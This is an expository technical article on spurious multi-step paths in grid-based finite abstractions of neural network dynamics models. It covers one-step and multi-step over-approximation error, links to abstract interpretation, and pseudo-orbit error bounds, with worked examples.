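# Spurious multi-step paths in finite abstractions of neural dynamics models

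## Finite abstractions of neural dynamics models

A neural dynamics model is a neural network trained to predict how a system changes from one moment to the next. It takes the system's current state, a list of numbers such as a car's position and velocity, and returns the next state. Feeding each output back in as the next input produces a trajectory:

x(t+1) = f(x(t)),

where f is the trained network. If the system also receives control inputs or suffers disturbances, f takes them as an extra argument. Engineers train such models on recorded data, often because nobody has good equations for the system. In safety-critical work they also want a proof that no trajectory starting in a given set of states ever enters a forbidden set. Simulation cannot supply one, since there are infinitely many starting states and no last time step at which to stop.

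A finite abstraction replaces this infinite problem with a finite one. The analyst divides the state space into finitely many cells and draws an arrow from each cell to every cell the network might move to in one step. A computer can search the resulting graph exhaustively. If no path leads from a starting cell to a forbidden one, the network is safe. If such a path exists, the network may still be safe, because the path may be spurious, meaning that no trajectory follows it from end to end even though each of its arrows matches a possible step.

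### Cells and transitions

The cells are usually boxes in a grid, and each state belongs to exactly one of them. A network can also send a state outside the grid. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) handles this with one extra abstract state for everything beyond the grid.

Write f(q) for the image of a cell q, meaning the set of all next states f(x) with x in q. Exact transitions would link q to q′ if and only if f(q) and q′ share a point. But f(q) is often a bent and folded shape with no simple description. Analysts therefore work with a computed bound R(q), a simpler set certain to contain f(q), and use this rule:

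draw q → q′ whenever R(q) ∩ q′ ≠ ∅.

The rule includes every real transition. It can also add a spurious transition from q to q′, which no state in q makes, when R(q) intersects q′ but f(q) does not.

Many network verifiers compute R(q) by propagating the whole cell through the network one layer at a time. They bound each layer's possible outputs with intervals or linear functions, which gives a set containing every possible final output. Others encode the network as constraints and use a solver to search the cell for an input that produces a particular output. If an exhaustive search finds no such input, then no input in the cell can produce that output.

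A loose bound can add spurious transitions. For example, let f(x) = x/2 + 1 on the interval from 0 to 4, with the cells [0,1), [1,2), [2,3) and [3,4). The image of [2,3) is [2, 2.5), which lies inside [2,3), so the cell's only exact transition is to itself. If the verifier returns the slightly larger bound [1.9, 2.6], that bound overlaps [1,2), and the graph gains a spurious transition from [2,3) to [1,2).

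The number of extra arrows in practice depends on the shape of the bound. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared shapes on mountain car with a neural network controller. In this standard test problem, an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. On a grid of 10,000 cells, axis-aligned boxes gave a cell 4.64 successors on average and 80 in the worst case. Convex polytopes, which fit the image more closely, reduced these to 4.37 and 51. Simulating randomly sampled states gave 3.77 and 10, and every arrow found this way is real. However, sampling can miss a transition, and a graph with a missing arrow can't be used to prove anything with certainty.

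### Why a clean search is a proof and a failed one is not

An abstraction is sound if it includes every behavior the network can produce. The rule above guarantees this for single steps and, by induction, for trajectories of any length.

Let x(0), x(1), x(2), … be any trajectory, and let q_t be the cell that contains x(t). We show by induction that q_0, q_1, …, q_T is a path in the graph for every T. The case T = 0 is trivial. Suppose the claim holds for T. Since x(T) lies in q_T, x(T+1) = f(x(T)) lies in f(q_T), and therefore in R(q_T). It also lies in q_{T+1}, so R(q_T) and q_{T+1} intersect. The graph therefore has an arrow from q_T to q_{T+1}, which extends the path by one step. The argument also holds with disturbances, as long as R(q) contains the next state for every state in q and every allowed disturbance.

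A cell is unsafe if it contains at least one forbidden state. Any trajectory from an initial state to a forbidden state follows a path from an initial cell to an unsafe cell. If there is no such path, no trajectory from an initial state reaches a forbidden state.

The proof does not work in reverse, so a path to an unsafe cell does not show that the system is unsafe. In the example, let the system start in [2,3) and let [1,2) be unsafe. Whenever x is at least 2, x/2 + 1 is also at least 2, so no trajectory drops below 2 and the system is always safe. The graph built from the loose bound nevertheless has a path from [2,3) to [1,2). This path depends on one spurious transition, which a tighter bound would remove. However, *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) points out that the abstraction is generally nondeterministic even when f is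 deterministic. States in the same cell can move to different cells, so a cell may have several successors that are all real.

### Why people chain cells

An analyst can either propagate the initial set through the network step by step or use cell chaining, which follows one-step arrows from cell to cell in the graph. One advantage of cell chaining is that it saves computation time. Bounding the network is the slow part, and cell chaining requires it only once. After that, checking a new initial set or forbidden set only requires searching the same graph again.

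*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports how long it takes to build and use a finite abstraction. The neural network is only the controller, and equations of motion supply the rest of the update, but together they form a rule x(t+1) = f(x(t)), so the same reasoning applies. For each cell, a verifier first determines every action the controller might choose somewhere in that cell. The method then uses the equations to bound the next states under each action and collects every cell the bound touches. On mountain car, with 341,523 cells, determining the actions took about 16 hours with the verifier Reluplex and 73 seconds with a faster one, ReluVal. Propagating sets of cells through the resulting abstraction took a couple of seconds. For a larger case, a notional aircraft collision-avoidance system with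 3.65 million cells, bounding took 175 CPU-hours.

Chaining also works for questions with no time limit. Let S_0 be the set of initial cells, and let S_{k+1} consist of S_k together with every successor of a cell in S_k. The sets never shrink and there are finitely many cells, so eventually a round adds nothing new. The set is then a fixed point, and every path from the initial cells stays inside it. If it contains no unsafe cell, the network is safe at every future step. In the example above, with exact transitions and [3,4) as the initial cell, the first round adds [2,3) and the second adds nothing, so trajectories from [3,4) never fall below 2.

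Julian and Kochenderfer used a shrinking version of this. They began with every cell of the mountain-car grid marked as possible and repeatedly replaced the marked set with its successors. In the end only states at the top of the hill remained, which proves that the car gets there from any starting position and velocity. They had to subdivide cells that had an arrow back to themselves, since such a cell never leaves the set. Many of these cells were at low speeds, where the car hardly moves in one step.

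The same experiment gives an estimate of false alarms. Julian and Kochenderfer added a disturbance to the engine's push, in units where full push is 1. The cell method proved that the car always reaches the goal for disturbances up to 0.25. In 10,000 simulations from random starting points, with the disturbance always working against the engine, the car reached the goal at every level below 0.5. The true limit could be lower than 0.5, because simulation proves nothing about the starting points it skips. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute part of the gap to over-approximation and expect smaller cells to narrow it.

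A graph can also be used to check properties about the order of events and about alternative futures, as well as whether a system ever enters a given region. In *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024) built such a graph for a neural dynamics model in the strict sense, a network that outputs the next state. They trained small networks, each with 20 rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged), on recordings of people drawing shapes by hand. To place the cells, they repeatedly cut a box in half, keeping a cut only if it raised the Shannon entropy of the sample points' distribution over the cells by more than a threshold. Regions dense with data therefore received smaller cells. This produced 28 cells for an angle shape and 27 for a letter P. They used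 a verification toolbox to compute the bounds for the transition rule.

Yang and colleagues then checked formulas in computation tree logic, a language for statements about some or all of the paths that branch out from a cell. For the angle shape, they found that every path in the graph from the starting cell goes next to cell 25. A statement about every path carries over from a sound graph to the network, because a sound graph contains all the network's behaviour. This graph is sound provided that they were justified in deleting certain self-loops (arrows from a cell to itself). They also reported that some path from the starting cell reaches cell 12 and, for the letter P, that some path goes from cell 4 to cell 16. These two results hold for the graph but may not hold for the network, because an over-approximation can contain spurious paths.

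The reverse case appears in *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems* (Yang, Mo and Xiang, 2024), a follow-up that replaces the single network with several smaller ones, each covering its own region. On an 11-cell graph, the statement that every next cell is cell 4 was false. This doesn't settle whether the statement is false for the neural model, because a single spurious transition is enough to make it false on the graph.

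All these proofs concern the network, and the physical system it imitates may behave differently. If the two never differ by more than some ε in one step, enlarging every R(q) by ε on each side makes the graph sound for the physical system too. Yang and colleagues prove that when the bound on a cell's image fits inside a single target cell with a margin of ε, the real system makes the same transition. Obtaining ε is a separate problem. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) gives a method for certifying how close a network stays to known equations, but there are no equations for human handwriting.

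### The cost of cells and the choice of where to put them

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A hundred divisions per variable make ten thousand cells for two variables, a million for three and a trillion for six. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the resulting choice between algorithms that slowly produce a small abstraction and algorithms that quickly produce a very large one. One recent approach reduces the number of variables before dividing the space into cells. In one case in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025), a network compresses a six-dimensional system to two dimensions, and the compressed space is divided into cells. The paper includes a theorem that the abstraction is sound.

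Another response is to place a fixed number of cells better. In *$S^3$*, Peper, Gast and colleagues (2026) keep the number of grid lines constant and move the lines by gradient descent. This requires a smooth measure of how far the graph's paths stray from real trajectories over a few steps. The measure they would ideally minimise has no usable gradient and took between 2.4 and 84 seconds per evaluation in their tests, so they use a smooth substitute, which took one or two hundredths of a second. The abstraction stays sound during tuning because every setting of the parameters gives a valid grid and they compute the transitions from bounds that contain the true image. The bounds require a known, twice-differentiable f, and a ReLU network is not differentiable at its kinks.

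Their mountain-car experiments, again with a neural controller, measured how much of the region from which the car does reach the top could be verified. The new method, a tuned grid, verified 23 percent with 70 divisions per variable and 30 percent with 100. Choosing only the proportions of the cells gave 17 and 28 percent. Splitting cells along false alarms, an older technique, gave 13 and 44 percent, so the tuned grid did better than splitting on the coarse grid and worse on the fine one. Even in the best case, the graph was sound but failed to prove that the car reaches the top from the remaining 56 percent of the region.

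Loose bounds account for only some of this. In the guide's experiments, Peper and colleagues also tested a simulated unicycle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, on a grid of 216,000 cells. With box-shaped bounds, they could verify 22 percent of the cells they estimated to be safe. With sampled transitions, where none is spurious and any missing ones could only make verification easier, the figure rose to 27 percent. Some of the remaining shortfall arises because cells that straddle the obstacle's edge count as part of it. A graph made entirely of real transitions can also contain paths that the vehicle cannot take.

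## Why sound transitions can form an impossible path

Even when transitions are exact, two consecutive arrows q → q′ → q″ guarantee only that

there is an x in q with f(x) in q′, and there is a y in q′ with f(y) in q″.

A trajectory through all three cells requires a single x in q such that f(x) lies in q′ and f(f(x)) lies in q″, so the state y that makes the second step must be the state where the first step landed, y = f(x). Suppose that every state entering q′ from q lands in the left half of q′, and that only states in the right half go on to q″. Each arrow then represents a real transition, but no trajectory can follow the path q → q′ → q″.

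Write f^i for f applied i times. The starting states that follow a path q_0, q_1, …, q_k form the set

S(q_0, …, q_k) = {x in q_0 : f^i(x) lies in q_i for every i from 0 to k}.

The path is spurious if this set is empty. *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012), a work on verifying fault-tolerant distributed algorithms, defines spurious paths equivalently and distinguishes them from spurious transitions. It removes spurious transitions but not spurious paths, because it has no method for detecting such paths in its infinite system.

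To follow a path q_0, …, q_k forwards, let P_0 = q_0 and P_i = q_i ∩ f(P_{i−1}). Each P_i contains exactly the states of q_i that a trajectory can occupy after visiting q_0, …, q_{i−1} in order, so the path is spurious exactly when P_k is empty. Peper and colleagues use this recursion to test paths that a model checker reports. A graph search only checks whether each q_i ∩ f(q_{i−1}) is empty. It can accept a spurious path because it starts each step from the whole cell q_{i−1}, including states that the earlier part of the path ruled out.

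Impossible paths can also arise in systems without neural networks or continuous states. *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking* (2011) gives the example of a traffic-light controller. Hiding the variable for the light's colour merges states that differ only in colour, and one merged state gains a transition to itself. A model checker then reports a run in which the light never returns to stop, although the full controller has no such run.

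### Ten steps of x + 0.3

The function f(x) = x + 0.3, which a network with a single linear layer can compute, maps each unit cell [i, i+1), where i is a whole number, to [i + 0.3, i + 1.3). This image overlaps only cells i and i+1, so each cell has exactly two arrows, one to itself and one to the next cell. Both arrows correspond to real moves. In cell 0, for example, 0.2 moves to 0.5 and 0.8 moves to 1.1.

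At each step, a path either stays in its current cell or advances to the next, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 ten-step paths from cell 0. The final cell's number equals the number of advances, so a path can end in any of the 11 cells from 0 to 10, and the number of paths ending in cell j is the binomial coefficient "10 choose j".

Real trajectories behave quite differently. Ten steps add exactly 3, so every x in [0, 1) ends in [3, 4), which is cell 3. To count the routes, note that the cell at step t is the whole-number part of x + 0.3t. As x increases from 0 towards 1, this changes only where x + 0.3t is a whole number. For t = 1, 2, …, 9, that happens at

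x = 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3.

At t = 10 there is no change inside the interval, because 0.3 × 10 is a whole number. The nine values cut [0, 1) into ten intervals of width 0.1. Two starting states in the same interval visit the same cells at every step. If they are in different intervals, one of the nine values lies between them, and they are in different cells at the step corresponding to that value. Real trajectories therefore follow exactly 10 paths.

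| Final cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths in the graph | 1 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 | 210 | 120 | 45 | 10 | 1 |
| Paths that a trajectory follows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other 1,014 paths are spurious, including 110 of the 120 that end in the right cell. The shortest spurious path has two steps, 0 → 1 → 2. States arriving in cell 1 from cell 0 lie in [1, 1.3), and their images lie in [1.3, 1.6), so they don't reach cell 2 on the next step. The arrow from 1 to 2 exists because of states in [1.7, 2), which no state from cell 0 can reach in one step. The path 0 → 0 → 0 → 0 → 0 is also spurious, because a state that starts below 0.1 is still in cell 0 after three steps, but no state is still there after four.

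How much the spurious paths matter depends on the property being checked. Every trajectory satisfies the requirement that the state be below 4 after ten steps, but 848 of the 1,024 paths end in cell 4 or beyond, and each would count as a violation. The graph also cannot show that the system ever leaves cell 0, since a path can take the self-loop forever. If the question is only which cells a trajectory from cell 0 visits at some time, however, the graph correctly gives all cells from 0 upwards, because its error is in the timing.

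### One-step and multi-step error

The false alarm in the earlier x/2 + 1 example had a different cause, a loose bound. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) names the two causes one-step error and multi-step error. One-step error is the excess from bounding the next states too loosely in a single step. Multi-step error is the excess from replacing the computed set with all the cells it touches before taking the next step. For x + 0.3, the bounds are exact, so the one-step error is zero and all 1,014 spurious paths come from multi-step error.

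In practice the two occur together. Cai and colleagues studied an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. In their model, a trained generator network replaces the camera, producing an image for each state. A second network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from the image, and a steering rule and equations of motion complete the update. The state consists of the distance from the centre line and the heading error, and the state space is divided into 128 × 128 cells.

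An earlier method bounded the steering command over a cell and then combined that bound with the cell's bounds on position and heading, as though any command could occur with any state in the cell. From one test cell, this method gave 18 successor cells. Cai and colleagues kept track of which commands go with which states and got 13. After two steps, the earlier method gave 55 cells and the tighter one gave 40. When they computed both steps together, without rounding up to cells in between, the count fell to 25. Tightening the bounds removed 15 cells and skipping the intermediate rounding removed another 15, a gain that Cai and colleagues attribute mainly to the smaller multi-step error. The proportions will vary with the starting cell.

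Their second system is much closer to x + 0.3. A car, again using generated images, brakes for a stopped vehicle ahead and must stop before the distance reaches zero. The state space covers distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second, divided into 100 × 100 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. One step lasts 0.05 seconds, so in the slowest row of cells the car can move at most 0.015 metres per step, a fortieth of a cell. A car close to a cell's edge can still cross it, so the graph has an arrow to the next cell nearer the obstacle. Chaining these arrows moves the reachable set one cell closer at every step until it includes a collision.

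Such a path covers 0.6 metres every 0.05 seconds, or 12 metres per second, in a row of cells where the top speed is 0.3 metres per second. It reaches the cell next to the obstacle after 99 steps, or just under five seconds, in which time a car holding 0.3 metres per second would have travelled about a metre and a half. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. For the convolutional controller, cell chaining with one-step transitions proved none of the remaining 6,537 safe, even at large distances and almost zero speed. For a second controller with transformer layers, it proved 390 cells safe. Timing errors are harmless when the question is which cells x + 0.3 ever visits, but here they make safety proofs fail because safety depends on the car stopping in time.

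The literature does not always separate the two errors. Peper and colleagues' guide attributes spurious trajectories to over-approximated successors, which explains the x/2 + 1 example but not x + 0.3, where no successor is over-approximated. The guide comes closer to separating them in its discussion of self-loops. Peper and colleagues point out that even an authentic self-loop can cause trouble, because the finite model is "memoryless" and does not distinguish states about to leave a cell from states that will remain. The same is true of arrows between different cells, as 0 → 1 → 2 shows.

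*Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016), which works with learned probabilistic models, describes paths that break at a middle state because it groups states that can make the next move with states that cannot. This is how multi-step error arises, but the paper calls the transition out of the middle state "spurious", even though some of the grouped states do make it. Under the stricter definition used here, that transition is real and only the path is spurious. The distinction matters because a tighter verifier can delete a spurious transition but must keep a real one. Removing multi-step error therefore requires different cells, transitions that span several steps, or abstract states that record past cells.

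### The same fault in abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation, the theory of sound program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s, describes this loss in general terms. Two maps connect sets of states with sets of cells. The abstraction map α takes a set of states to the set of all cells it touches. The concretization map γ takes a set of cells to the union of those cells. The best abstraction of f is then

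f^A = α ∘ f ∘ γ,

read from right to left: take all the states in the given cells, apply f, and collect every cell touched by the result. For a partition into cells, this is exactly the one-step graph with no spurious transitions. Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2025), in *The Best of Abstract Interpretations*, trace the notion to a 1979 paper by the Cousots, who proved that an abstract function is sound if and only if its result always includes that of f^A.

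Applying f^A twice gives a sound result for two steps, though not necessarily the best one. Any set of states S is contained in γ(α(S)), the union of the cells it touches, and enlarging a set can only enlarge its image. Therefore

(f ∘ f)^A = α ∘ f ∘ f ∘ γ ⊆ α ∘ f ∘ (γ ∘ α) ∘ f ∘ γ = f^A ∘ f^A.

The two sides differ only in the γ ∘ α in the middle, which causes the multi-step error by rounding the intermediate set up to whole cells. For x + 0.3, two steps take cell 0 to [0.6, 1.6), so (f ∘ f)^A gives cells 0 and 1, while f^A ∘ f^A gives cells 0, 1 and 2. After ten steps, the best abstraction of the whole computation gives only cell 3, but ten applications of f^A give all 11 cells.

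Miné's lecture slides *Approximations* (2013) give a still smaller example, using intervals of whole numbers. The first operation doubles every number in {0, 1}, giving {0, 2}, and the second discards everything above 1, leaving {0}. An interval analysis has to represent {0, 2} as the interval from 0 to 2, which also contains 1. The 1 survives the second operation, so the analysis returns the interval from 0 to 1, even though each operation on its own has the best possible interval result.

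The property that prevents this is completeness. An abstraction is complete for f if

α ∘ f = f^A ∘ α,

so that rounding a set up to whole cells before applying f never changes which cells the result touches. *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* gives a contrast from arithmetic, with an abstraction that retains only the signs of numbers. It is complete for squaring, because the sign of a number determines the sign of its square. It is incomplete for addition, because −1 + 1 is zero but "negative plus positive" could have any sign. Completeness survives composition, as Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, recall, so an abstraction that is complete for one step is complete for any number of steps.

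There is a dual property. Giacobazzi and Ranzato write α-completeness for the equation above and γ-completeness for

f ∘ γ = γ ∘ f^A,

which requires the image of any set of cells to be exactly a union of cells. Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove that either property is enough for repeated application of f^A to give the best abstraction of the repeated step.

In 2000, Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari worked out a systematic way to make an incomplete abstraction complete by refining the abstract domain as little as possible. Completeness is more than the task needs, however, because the chained result only has to match the best abstraction of the whole program. Giacobazzi and Ranzato show that a least refinement does not always exist for this weaker goal.

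### Two conditions that rule out spurious paths

For a partition into cells with exact transitions, the two forms of completeness reduce to conditions on individual cells. α-completeness means that each cell maps into a single cell, because applying the equation to a single state x in q shows that the image of q can touch only the cell containing the image of x. γ-completeness means that the image of each cell covers every cell it touches. Giacobazzi and Ranzato's results concern the set of cells reached at the end. The two proofs below show that under either condition, every finite path is also followed by a real trajectory that visits its cells in order.

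Suppose f maps every cell q into a single cell q′, so that f(q) ⊆ q′. Each cell then has exactly one outgoing arrow. Take a path q_0, …, q_k and any state x in q_0. Since f(q_0) ⊆ q_1, f(x) lies in q_1. Since f(q_1) ⊆ q_2, f(f(x)) lies in q_2, and so on to q_k. Every state in q_0 therefore follows the path, so the path is real. For a deterministic f, such a partition is a bisimulation, meaning that two states in the same cell always have next states in the same cell, and therefore pass through the same sequence of cells from then on.

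The earlier map x/2 + 1 meets this condition. With exact transitions, cells [0,1) and [1,2) both lead only to [1,2), while [2,3) and [3,4) both lead only to [2,3). Once a tight bound removes the spurious arrow, no multi-step error remains.

The map x + 0.3 fails the condition with unit cells but meets it with cells of width 0.1, since each of these lands exactly on the cell three places to the right. Cells of width 0.3 also meet it, because each lands exactly on the next cell, but cells of width 0.2 do not, so smaller cells are not always better. The image of [0, 0.2) is [0.3, 0.5), which overlaps both [0.2, 0.4) and [0.4, 0.6). The path [0, 0.2) → [0.2, 0.4) → [0.4, 0.6) is impossible because it would need a starting state x in [0, 0.2) with x + 0.6 < 0.6.

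**Every image covers the cells it touches.** Suppose that whenever there is an arrow from q to q′, all of q′ lies inside f(q). Then for any path q_0, …, q_k and any state z in q_k, some state in q_{k−1} moves to z, because f(q_{k−1}) contains all of q_k. For the same reason, some state in q_{k−2} moves to that state in q_{k−1}. Continuing backwards gives a starting state in q_0 whose trajectory visits every cell of the path in order and ends at z. In the earlier recursion, P_i is the whole of q_i at every step, so rounding up to whole cells adds nothing. In dynamical systems theory, this covering property is characteristic of a Markov partition.

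A small ReLU network provides an example. On the interval [0, 1], the tent map is

T(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 1/2).

The tent map equals 2x up to x = 1/2 and 2 − 2x after that, so its graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The cells are the closed halves [0, 1/2] and [1/2, 1]. They share the point 1/2, a small exception to the rule that each state belongs to one cell. Without 1/2, the left half's image would not include 1 and so would not cover the right half. A trajectory that hits 1/2 can be assigned to either cell, and the soundness argument still works.

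Each half maps onto the whole of [0, 1], so each cell has an arrow to itself and one to the other cell. There are 2^k paths of k steps from either half, and real trajectories follow all of them. The starting states that follow any one path form an interval of length 1/2^(k+1).

Whether spurious paths occur depends on how the images of the cells line up with the cell edges. Stretching does not create these paths by itself, although it affects how far one can stray once it exists. The tent map doubles the distance between two nearby states in the same half at every step, and all of its paths are real. For x + 0.3, which leaves distances unchanged, 1,014 of 1,024 paths are spurious.

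Moving the cut in the tent map from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough to create a spurious path. The new cells are L = [0, 0.6] and R = [0.6, 1]. The image of L is still [0, 1], but the image of R is [0, 0.8], which covers only half of R. All four arrows remain real, but the path R → R → L → L is spurious. A state following it would lie in [0.6, 0.8] after the first step, in [0.4, 0.6] after the second, and in [0.8, 1] after the third, which does not meet L.

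The two conditions differ in whether a path to an unsafe cell proves a violation. If images cover the cells they touch, each state in the last cell of a path is reached by some trajectory from q_0, so such a path is proof, provided that every state of q_0 is an allowed starting state. If instead each cell maps into a single cell, a trajectory follows the path to the unsafe cell but may miss the forbidden part of that cell. Neither condition guarantees that the graph is informative. In the tent map cut at 1/2, every sequence of halves is possible, so the graph rules out none of them.

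A grid chosen for a trained network is unlikely to meet either condition exactly. Even x + 0.3 is difficult on a computer, because 0.3 has no exact binary representation and single precision stores it as 5,033,165/2^24. Suppose an analyst wants to keep the whole numbers as cell edges and have each cell map into a single cell. In exact arithmetic, the fractional parts of successive multiples of the stored number eventually include every multiple of 1/2^24 between 0 and 1, so each of those points separates starting states with different futures. The analyst would need 16,777,216 cells per unit of length, instead of the ten needed for exactly 0.3.

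## How far a spurious path can stray from real trajectories

No trajectory follows a spurious path, but each arrow in the path still stands for a step that the network makes or nearly makes. Picking one such step for every arrow gives a sequence of states that follows the network except for a bounded jump after each step. Mathematicians call this a pseudo-orbit or a chain. *Streams and Graphs of Dynamical Systems* (2024) traces "chain" to Conley and "pseudo-orbit" to Bowen, and notes that the two words are now often synonyms. How far a path strays depends on the size of the jumps and on whether the network shrinks or magnifies them afterwards.

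### From a path to a pseudo-orbit

Let δ be the largest cell diameter, the greatest distance between two states in the same cell. Let ε be the bounding excess, so that every point of the computed bound R(q) lies within ε of some point of the true image f(q).

Take any path q_0, q_1, …, q_N. The arrow from q_i to q_{i+1} means that R(q_i) and q_{i+1} share a point r_i, so some state x_i in q_i has its image within ε of r_i. Choose such an x_i for each arrow, and let x_N be any state in the last cell. Since r_i and x_{i+1} both lie in q_{i+1}, they are at most δ apart, and

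|f(x_i) − x_{i+1}| ≤ |f(x_i) − r_i| + |r_i − x_{i+1}| ≤ ε + δ.

The jump is therefore at most δ + ε. The ε comes from one-step error and the δ from multi-step error.

Osipenko (1998) proved this in *Symbolic Analysis of the Chain Recurrent Trajectories of Dynamical Systems* for exact transitions between closed cells, where ε is zero. The states have to be chosen carefully, because arbitrary states from the cells of the path can give jumps as large as δ plus the diameter of the largest image. Conversely, Osipenko proved that every pseudo-orbit with jumps smaller than r traces a path in the graph, where r is the smallest gap between the image of a cell and any cell that the image does not touch.

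For x + 0.3 with unit cells, the image of cell i is 0.3 away from cell i − 1 and 0.7 away from cell i + 2, so r = 0.3. If a map's output always differs from x + 0.3 by less than 0.3, all its trajectories therefore follow paths in the same graph. Both x + 0.1 and x + 0.5 meet this condition, so the graph has both slow and fast paths.

### How the jumps add up

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all states x and y. Let y_0 = x_0 and y_{i+1} = f(y_i), so that y is the real trajectory with the same start as the pseudo-orbit, and let e_i = |x_i − y_i|. Then e_0 = 0 and

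e_{i+1} ≤ |x_{i+1} − f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) − f(y_i)| ≤ (δ + ε) + L·e_i.

Each step multiplies the old error by at most L and adds at most one new jump. After N steps,

e_N ≤ (δ + ε)(1 + L + L² + … + L^{N−1}) = (δ + ε)(L^N − 1)/(L − 1).

The sum equals N(δ + ε) when L = 1. When L is less than 1, it stays below (δ + ε)/(1 − L) however long the path is. The bound applies to every state in the last cell, q_N, because x_N could be any of them.

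The table gives the bound as a multiple of δ + ε.

| Steps N | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 187 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 50 | 45,497 |

To keep the bound at 0.1 after 50 steps, δ + ε must be at most 0.02 for L = 0.8, 0.002 for L = 1 and 0.0000022 for L = 1.2. With two state variables, exact bounds and distance measured by the larger coordinate difference, this requires 2,500, 250,000 and about 207 billion square cells per unit of area, respectively.

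These bounds are worst cases. For x + 0.3, L is 1, and the path that advances one cell at every step passes through 0.7, 1.7, 2.7 and so on up to 10.7. At each step, the map moves the point by 0.3 and the jump adds 0.7. The real trajectory from 0.7 reaches 3.7 after ten steps, so the path has strayed by 7, while the bound is 10. L is also a worst case, since it is set by the steepest part of the network, which a given path may never visit.

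The bound also guarantees that a search will find no path to an unsafe cell if the initial set is a union of whole cells and every real trajectory from it stays farther than the bound from the forbidden set at each step. Such a path would put a forbidden state within the bound of a real trajectory, which contradicts the second condition.

In the earlier x/2 + 1 example, L is 0.5, so paths always stay within 2(δ + ε) of real trajectories. Trajectories starting in [2,3) never drop below 2. If the forbidden set is everything up to 1.9, cells and bounds with δ + ε ≤ 0.05 are enough to prove safety for all time, provided that 2 is a cell edge. If the forbidden set is everything below 2, there is no margin. Because 2 maps to itself, a bound that extends even slightly below 2 creates a false alarm at any resolution.

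### Contraction and approximate bisimulation

A large body of work on controller design builds on the case L < 1. Girard and Pappas introduced approximate bisimulation in 2007. It is a relation between the states of two systems in which related states are within a chosen precision p of each other, and whenever either system makes a move, the other can make a move that leaves them related. If such a relation holds between the finite graph and the real system, every path stays within p of some trajectory for all time, and vice versa.

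Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems*, construct such graphs for systems that switch between several differential equations. Incremental stability means that trajectories that start in different states but switch in the same way converge. The abstract states are grid points, and η is the greatest distance from any state of the system to its nearest grid point. Girard and colleagues compute where the system goes from each grid point in one sampling period and draw an arrow to every grid point within η of the result.

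The proof uses the same recursion as above. A Lyapunov function, here a measure of the distance between two states, shrinks by a fixed factor in each period, and rounding to the grid adds a term that depends on η. If the factor is L and the function is ordinary distance, two states within p of each other stay that close as long as Lp + η ≤ p, or η ≤ (1 − L)p. If there is an error e in computing the next state, η becomes η + e, just as ε is added to δ for cells.

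For systems with a common Lyapunov function, a fine enough grid achieves any precision, but weaker contraction requires a finer grid. In a voltage converter example from Girard and colleagues, distances between trajectories shrink by only about 0.7 percent per period, so guaranteeing precision p requires a grid parameter η of at most p/145. With η of about 0.018, the guaranteed precision was 2.6, while the controller had to keep the state within a region measuring 0.4 by 0.1. Girard and colleagues say the resulting model is of no practical use by itself.

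An engineer could train a neural dynamics model to have L < 1 by limiting the size of its weights. However, if such a network maps a closed region into itself, every trajectory in the region converges to a single resting state, so the network can't represent a system with a lasting oscillation or two stable resting states there.

### A finer grid over a fixed horizon

With N fixed, the factor (L^N − 1)/(L − 1) is constant, so the distance from real trajectories goes to zero as δ and ε do, but both have to shrink. If an analyst enlarges every bound by a fixed margin to cover the difference between the network and the physical system, finer cells don't remove that margin's contribution to ε.

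Refinement may shorten the distance without removing any spurious paths. Take x + 0.3 again, with cells of width 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008. One step moves a state by 1.5, 7.5 and 37.5 cells respectively, so each cell has two successors at every width. Ten steps from the cell that starts at 0 give these results:

| Cell width | Where paths in the graph end | Where trajectories end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 to 4.2 | 3 to 3.2 |
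| 0.04 | 2.8 to 3.24 | 3 to 3.04 |
| 0.008 | 2.96 to 3.048 | 3 to 3.008 |

At all three cell widths, there are 1,024 paths, and trajectories follow only two of them, one for each half of the starting cell. The paths end in 11 different cells, but the trajectories all end in the same one. The fraction of spurious paths stays the same as the grid gets finer, but on the finest grid every spurious path ends within 0.05 of a real trajectory's endpoint.

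Osipenko (2020), in *Encodings of trajectories and invariant measures*, proves that when transitions are exact, the set of pseudo-orbits traced by paths converges to the set of trajectories as the cells shrink, in a topology that compares sequences over finite stretches of time. Osipenko assumes that f has a continuous inverse, which a trained network may lack, but the argument needs only the continuity of f for paths followed forwards.

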